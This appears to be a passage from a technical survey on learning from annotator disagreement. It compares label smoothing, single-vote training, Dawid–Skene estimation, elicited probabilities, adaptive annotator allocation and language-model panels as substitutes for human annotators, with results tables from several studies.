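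Kohli tested three values of β on ChaosNLI with one model seed and five draws of annotators.

| Added count β | Target for 3/0/0 | KL, N = 3 | Entropy correlation, N = 3 | KL, N = 10 | Entropy correlation, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100/0/0 | 0.160 | 0.552 | 0.150 | 0.594 |
| 1/3 | 83/8/8 | 0.159 | 0.575 | 0.137 | 0.617 |
| 1/2 | 78/11/11 | 0.173 | 0.543 | 0.138 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 67/17/17 | 0.209 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 0.608 |

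With smoothing (β = 1/3), ten annotators reach a KL divergence of 0.137, almost matching the 0.136 from 100 annotators. Without smoothing, it took 50 annotators to reach 0.137 on the five-seed average curve. The gain in entropy correlation is smaller and could be chance (p = 0.12, against 0.004 for KL divergence). Ten annotators with smoothing score 0.617 on entropy correlation, which is between the average scores for 10 and 20 annotators without smoothing and below the 0.640 from 100.

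Heavy smoothing hurts at N = 3 because it introduces an error that training can't average out. When every item has the same N, the formula mixes the observed shares with an even split, which gets a weight of Kβ/(N + Kβ). With β = 1 and three annotators, that weight is one half. A clear 98/1/1 item then has an average target of 66/17/17, and labelling more items doesn't change that. With ten annotators the weight falls to 23%, so the choice of β matters less. The best β was the smallest Kohli tried, so a smaller one might work better.

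An even split is a crude guess about the missing votes. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) uses votes on similar items instead. It groups items and annotators with similar patterns of labels, then replaces each small-sample distribution with one estimated from the groups. This could help most where people hesitate between two particular labels and almost never choose the third, since an even split adds as much to the third label as to the plausible one when neither has votes.

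### Training on one vote at a time

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh keep the vote shares unchanged but change how the model receives them. In each pass through the training data, an item's target is one annotator's answer. Their multipass scheme shuffles an item's votes once, then uses one per pass in that order, starting again after the last. Their other scheme, stochastic label sampling, draws a vote at random before each pass. For an item with five votes split 3/1/1, five passes of multipass use every vote exactly once, while five random draws miss both minority votes about 8% of the time.

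They tested both schemes on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, with about 51 votes per photograph. They trained a network from scratch on 80% of the images for 200 passes and measured its loss on the rest against the full distributions of human votes. The losses below are averages over five seeds, and lower is better.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random draws | Multipass | Multipass, another order |
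|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.508 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.523 |

Single votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. Taken at face value, ten votes per image with multipass are as good as a soft label from 25 votes. All five seeds agreed in nine of the comparisons, which gives p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can produce with five seeds. None of the 12 results remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The results are also not independent, because each soft-label score is the baseline for three of them.

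The soft-label scores don't improve steadily, and the 0.563 for 50 votes is far from the 0.510 that the same method reached with everyone's votes, about 51 per image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew the 50 with replacement, so some votes are repeated and others left out, but it is unclear whether this can explain such a large gap. With everyone's votes, random draws had no clear advantage (0.505).

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh describe the benefit as strongest with five and ten votes, but in their table it is about as large with 50. If scarce votes were the cause, the benefit should shrink with more votes. A target that keeps changing is harder to memorise, which probably explains part of the benefit, but this effect should also shrink with more votes, so the benefit with 50 votes remains unexplained.

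Multipass needs no extra annotation, so it is worth trying wherever a project has the individual votes or their counts. It suits long training better than the short fine-tuning common for language models. Kohli trained for five passes, in which multipass would show the model only five of an item's votes, even if the project had collected more. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh list testing on ChaosNLI as future work.

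### Estimating one true answer per item

Dawid–Skene estimation, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

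Weighting answers by each annotator's reliability is the right tool when there is a correct answer and some annotators are much better than others. Suppose one annotator who is right 95% of the time says "yes", and two who are each right 60% of the time say "no". A majority vote gives "no". With weighting, the first annotator's answer gives odds of 19 to 1 for "yes" and the other two together give 2.25 to 1 for "no", so the combined odds are about 8 to 1 for "yes".

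The same arithmetic can remove real disagreement from a label distribution. Suppose 20 annotators, each assumed to be right 80% of the time, judge a chatbot's reply, and 14 call it unsafe while six call it safe. Each vote multiplies the odds by four for or against "unsafe", so the eight extra "unsafe" votes give odds of 65,536 to 1. The votes are split 70/30, but the estimate is practically 100/0. That estimate is correct if the six people made mistakes, but not if 30% of the public really do find the reply safe.

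Kohli tested this on DICES. The method assigned more than 99% probability to its answer for 92% of the DICES-990 conversations and 98% of those in DICES-350. The table uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) to compare both the method's labels and the plain vote shares with the vote shares in the full pool.

| N | DICES-990, vote shares | DICES-990, Dawid–Skene | DICES-350, vote shares | DICES-350, Dawid–Skene |
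|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.093 | 0.014 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

As annotators are added on DICES-990, the Dawid–Skene labels move further from the full distribution, while the vote shares move closer. The entropy of the Dawid–Skene labels is also a weak indicator of which conversations divide people. At N = 20, its correlation with the full pool's entropy is 0.30 on DICES-990 and 0.27 on DICES-350, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for vote shares. Too few ratings per annotator can't be the main reason, because nearly everyone in DICES-350 rated every conversation.

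The method treats a real difference of opinion as poor accuracy on one of the two labels. According to its fitted error rates, annotators recognise a truly unsafe conversation 78% to 83% of the time but a truly safe one only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance. Other figures suggest that Kohli swapped the two labels, in which case these rates should be reversed.

Kohli points out that the comparison uses the raw shares as its standard, so it penalises Dawid–Skene for departing from them, which the method was designed to do. Kohli compared only the labels and trained no models on them.

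A project that wants distributions could still use the estimated error rates, for example to find annotators who gave every conversation the same rating. It could then remove them and use the plain vote shares of everyone else. When nobody knows how much of the disagreement is error, it makes sense to try both assumptions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, excludes two annotators and then scores its classifiers against both Dawid–Skene estimates and smoothed vote shares, on 1,200 items with three to six annotators each.

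### Asking each annotator for probabilities

An annotator who hesitates between two labels can report only one of them in an ordinary vote. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), 248 people labeled photographs by giving the most likely category and its probability. They could also add a second category with its probability, and they marked any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone answered "truck" with 70% and "automobile" with 20%, the remaining 10% went to the categories that person had not ruled out.

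They collected about six such answers for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which were chosen because people disagreed on them. They then trained networks that differed only in the labels of 900 images. Six detailed answers per image worked about as well as 51 ordinary votes. The loss against the human label distributions of other images was 1.37 with the six detailed answers and 1.33 with soft labels from about 51 votes, compared with 2.03 with hard labels. When they trained on one person's answer at a time, the loss was 1.28 with the detailed answers and 1.29 with the votes.

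Collecting fewer but more detailed answers does not save annotation time. A detailed answer took a median of 32 seconds and an ordinary vote about 1.8, so six detailed answers took 192 seconds per image and 51 votes took 92. Collins and colleagues also tried using only the top category and its probability. They estimate that six of these shorter answers would take 77 seconds, and the loss was 1.32, within the margin of error of the other results. But the time estimate assumes that each part of the long form takes the same time, and nobody timed the short form separately.

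Detailed answers make the most sense when annotators are scarce, such as when only a few specialists can judge a medical image. With a single annotator per image, detailed answers gave much better results than ordinary votes. That comparison also doesn't account for time, and one detailed answer takes as long as 18 votes.

The two methods also measure different things. If everyone is 51% sure that a picture shows a frog and 49% sure that it shows a toad, they all vote "frog", but their detailed answers average 51/49. The unanimous label is the right one for a model that should predict how people would vote. Collins and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to consider how 100 others would answer. This may work less well on moral questions, since someone can be certain that a reply is offensive without knowing how many people disagree.

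### Sending more annotators to contested items

In all the efficiency curves, every item has the same number of annotators, which wastes labels on items that everyone labels the same way. An item's expected error under the squared-error formula is v/N, where N is its number of annotators and v is the probability that two random annotators disagree. For a fixed number of labels, the total error is lowest when each item's N is proportional to √v.

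Suppose half the items split 62/25/13 and half split 98/1/1, with a budget of ten labels per item on average. The average squared error is lowest with about 16 annotators for each contested item and four for each clear one. This lowers it by a quarter compared with an even division, as much as collecting a third more labels would. For KL divergence, an uneven division lowers the average error by only a few percent, because the expected error depends much less on how contested an item is. With ten annotators per item, the expected KL divergence is about 0.12 for the contested items and 0.05 for the clear ones.

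Older work on allocating votes aimed to find each item's true label rather than its label distribution. With a small budget, the method in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) collects fewer labels for the most evenly divided items, because settling them would take too many votes. Those items get the most labels only when the budget is large. A project that wants distributions doesn't have this reason to avoid evenly divided items.

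In practice, it is hard to find the items annotators disagree on before paying for the labels. Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, train a model to predict disagreement from a few items with several labels each, then request labels for the items where the predicted disagreement differs most from the main model's uncertainty. Their method needed at least 24% fewer annotations on average across several datasets. *ACTOR* (2023) gives the model a separate output for each annotator and reports saving up to 70% of the annotation budget. The two percentages are relative to different baselines. *ACTOR*'s approach also only works if the same people label many items.

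The variance of an item's ratings can be predicted only moderately well from its text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and observed variances, though the true correlations are probably higher because variances observed from only about four to 11 ratings per item are noisy. Their models also tended to underestimate how strongly people disagreed on the most polarised items, where extra annotators are most needed.

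Collecting three votes on every item and asking 12 more people only if the three disagree biases the labels. If an item's true label shares are 62/25/13, the first three annotators agree 26% of the time, and the project then records a unanimous answer. Averaged over all outcomes, the recorded shares are 68/21/11. Labeling more items won't remove this error, so a model trained on such labels would learn to be too confident. A project can avoid the bias by using the text of the items to choose which ones get more votes, or by using the first three votes only to make that choice and leaving them out of the soft labels.

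### How many people is a panel of language models worth?

Language models label items for a tiny fraction of what people cost, so one option is to collect labels from many models and treat them as votes. Li and colleagues did this with a panel of 32 models from ten companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. They compared the panel's vote shares with those of the 100 people who had labeled each item, and calculated how many randomly drawn people would match the panel's squared error. On the MNLI pairs, one person's answer has an expected squared error of 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the panel matched 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, people. It matched 3.8 people on the SNLI pairs and 3.4 on the abductive items. A different panel of 32 models matched only 1.5 people on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity.

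More models would barely help, because the models make the same mistakes on the same items. Li and colleagues' figures for the MNLI pairs imply an average correlation of about 0.42 between two models' errors. By the formula for correlated annotators, averaging five models would leave 54% of a single model's error variance, 32 would leave 44%, and an unlimited number would leave 42%. Averaging 32 independent people would leave 3% of one person's error variance. Li and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar models would be worth 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three tasks, hardly more than the 32 models they used were worth.

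Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine models missed the majority human answer on 51 of 1,000 MNLI pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes were false contradictions. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Weighting the models by accuracy or applying Dawid–Skene estimation closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent models would have achieved. Kohli estimates that the panel is worth about two independent votes. A group of human votes is also worth fewer independent votes than its size, since people also tend to depart from the majority on the same hard items.

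A few models can still be better than one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a majority vote across models raised the models' agreement with people by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, almost as much as the 0.08 gained from a majority vote across three people. This fits the formula, in which most of the benefit comes from the first few models.

The choice of models matters more than their number. Li and colleagues started from the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. In all eight cases they tested, the new panel was more accurate and closer to the human distributions, by the equivalent of 11% to 33% more people. On the MNLI pairs, five models chosen this way were equivalent to about 2.5 people, slightly more than all 32 models together. These gains are probably somewhat overestimated,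 because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items.

### Asking one model for the whole distribution

Each of the 32 models gave a single label, which could not show uncertainty. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. They used 120 comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group. One answer from a single model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human ratings.

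A model can match a few annotators without being very accurate. If 40% of a group would call a comment toxic, the share among five people is typically off by 22 percentage points, and the share among three by 28. A model matches them if its own estimate is typically off by no more than that. Its answers vary little, which is an advantage over a small sample of people, but it also means that asking the model again hardly improves the estimate. Adding people keeps reducing their sampling error, so their estimate would soon be more accurate than the model's, which would still be biased.

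People who made the same kind of guess did worse than the models and tended to underestimate how many others would object. Amin and colleagues also found that longer reasoning could make a model's estimates worse. They think the model starts applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's answers. They expect models to be least reliable for small or rarely documented groups, whose ratings are also the hardest to get.

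### Combining a few human labels with a model's estimate

A project doesn't have to choose between people and models. If a model's estimate is as accurate as m people, and its errors are unrelated to the sampling error in the human votes, it can count as m extra votes:

(c + m q) / (N + m)

Here q is the model's estimate of a label's share. This is Dirichlet smoothing with the model's estimate in place of an even split. For votes of 3/0/0, an estimate of 60/30/10 and m = 3, the target is 80/15/5. Measured by squared error, this target is as accurate as one from N + m annotators. A model equivalent to three annotators doubles the effective number when there are three, but adds only 15% when there are 20, so it helps most where human labels are fewest.

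The benefit for training may be smaller. Sampling errors in human votes differ from item to item and mostly cancel, while a model that sees contradictions everywhere makes the same kind of error throughout the dataset. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) has results that fit this. It compares several sources of labels for the same MNLI pairs, and the table shows how far each was from the ChaosNLI distributions, and how far a RoBERTa model trained on it was from the distributions of new pairs. (The last column multiplies the printed scores by three, for the same reason as with Chen and colleagues' results.)

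| Source of the training labels | KL divergence of the labels | KL divergence after training |
|---|---|---|
| Five original annotators | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 with human explanations | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 100 annotators | 0 | 0.18 |

Training on Llama 3's labels gives no better result than training on labels from five people, even though Llama 3's labels look far better. They look better partly because KL divergence heavily penalises the zero probabilities given to labels that none of the five people chose. The rest of the discrepancy is probably because training removes much of the human sampling error but little of Llama 3's bias. The explanations, in which experts wrote why they chose a label, mainly improved the prediction of the most common label, raising its F1 score from 0.52 to about 0.61, the same as with five annotators. But written explanations cost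 much more than votes, and some of these public sentence pairs may have been in Llama 3's training data.

Human labels can reliably correct a model's bias in averages over a whole dataset. Suppose a model labels 40% of 10,000 conversations unsafe. People then label a random 500 of them, and they label 50% unsafe where the model labeled 42%. Adding the eight-point difference to the model's 40% gives a corrected estimate of 48%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes more refined versions of this correction, which stay valid however biased the model is, as long as researchers know each item's chance of going to a human annotator. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) applies such corrections where no single label is right. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that regression estimates improve when they use a model's probabilities and not only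 its top label.

These methods correct a percentage or a regression result, not the label distribution of each item, so they don't directly provide soft labels for training. They are more useful for evaluation, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and co-authors that no such correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half when the judging model is no more capable than the model it evaluates.
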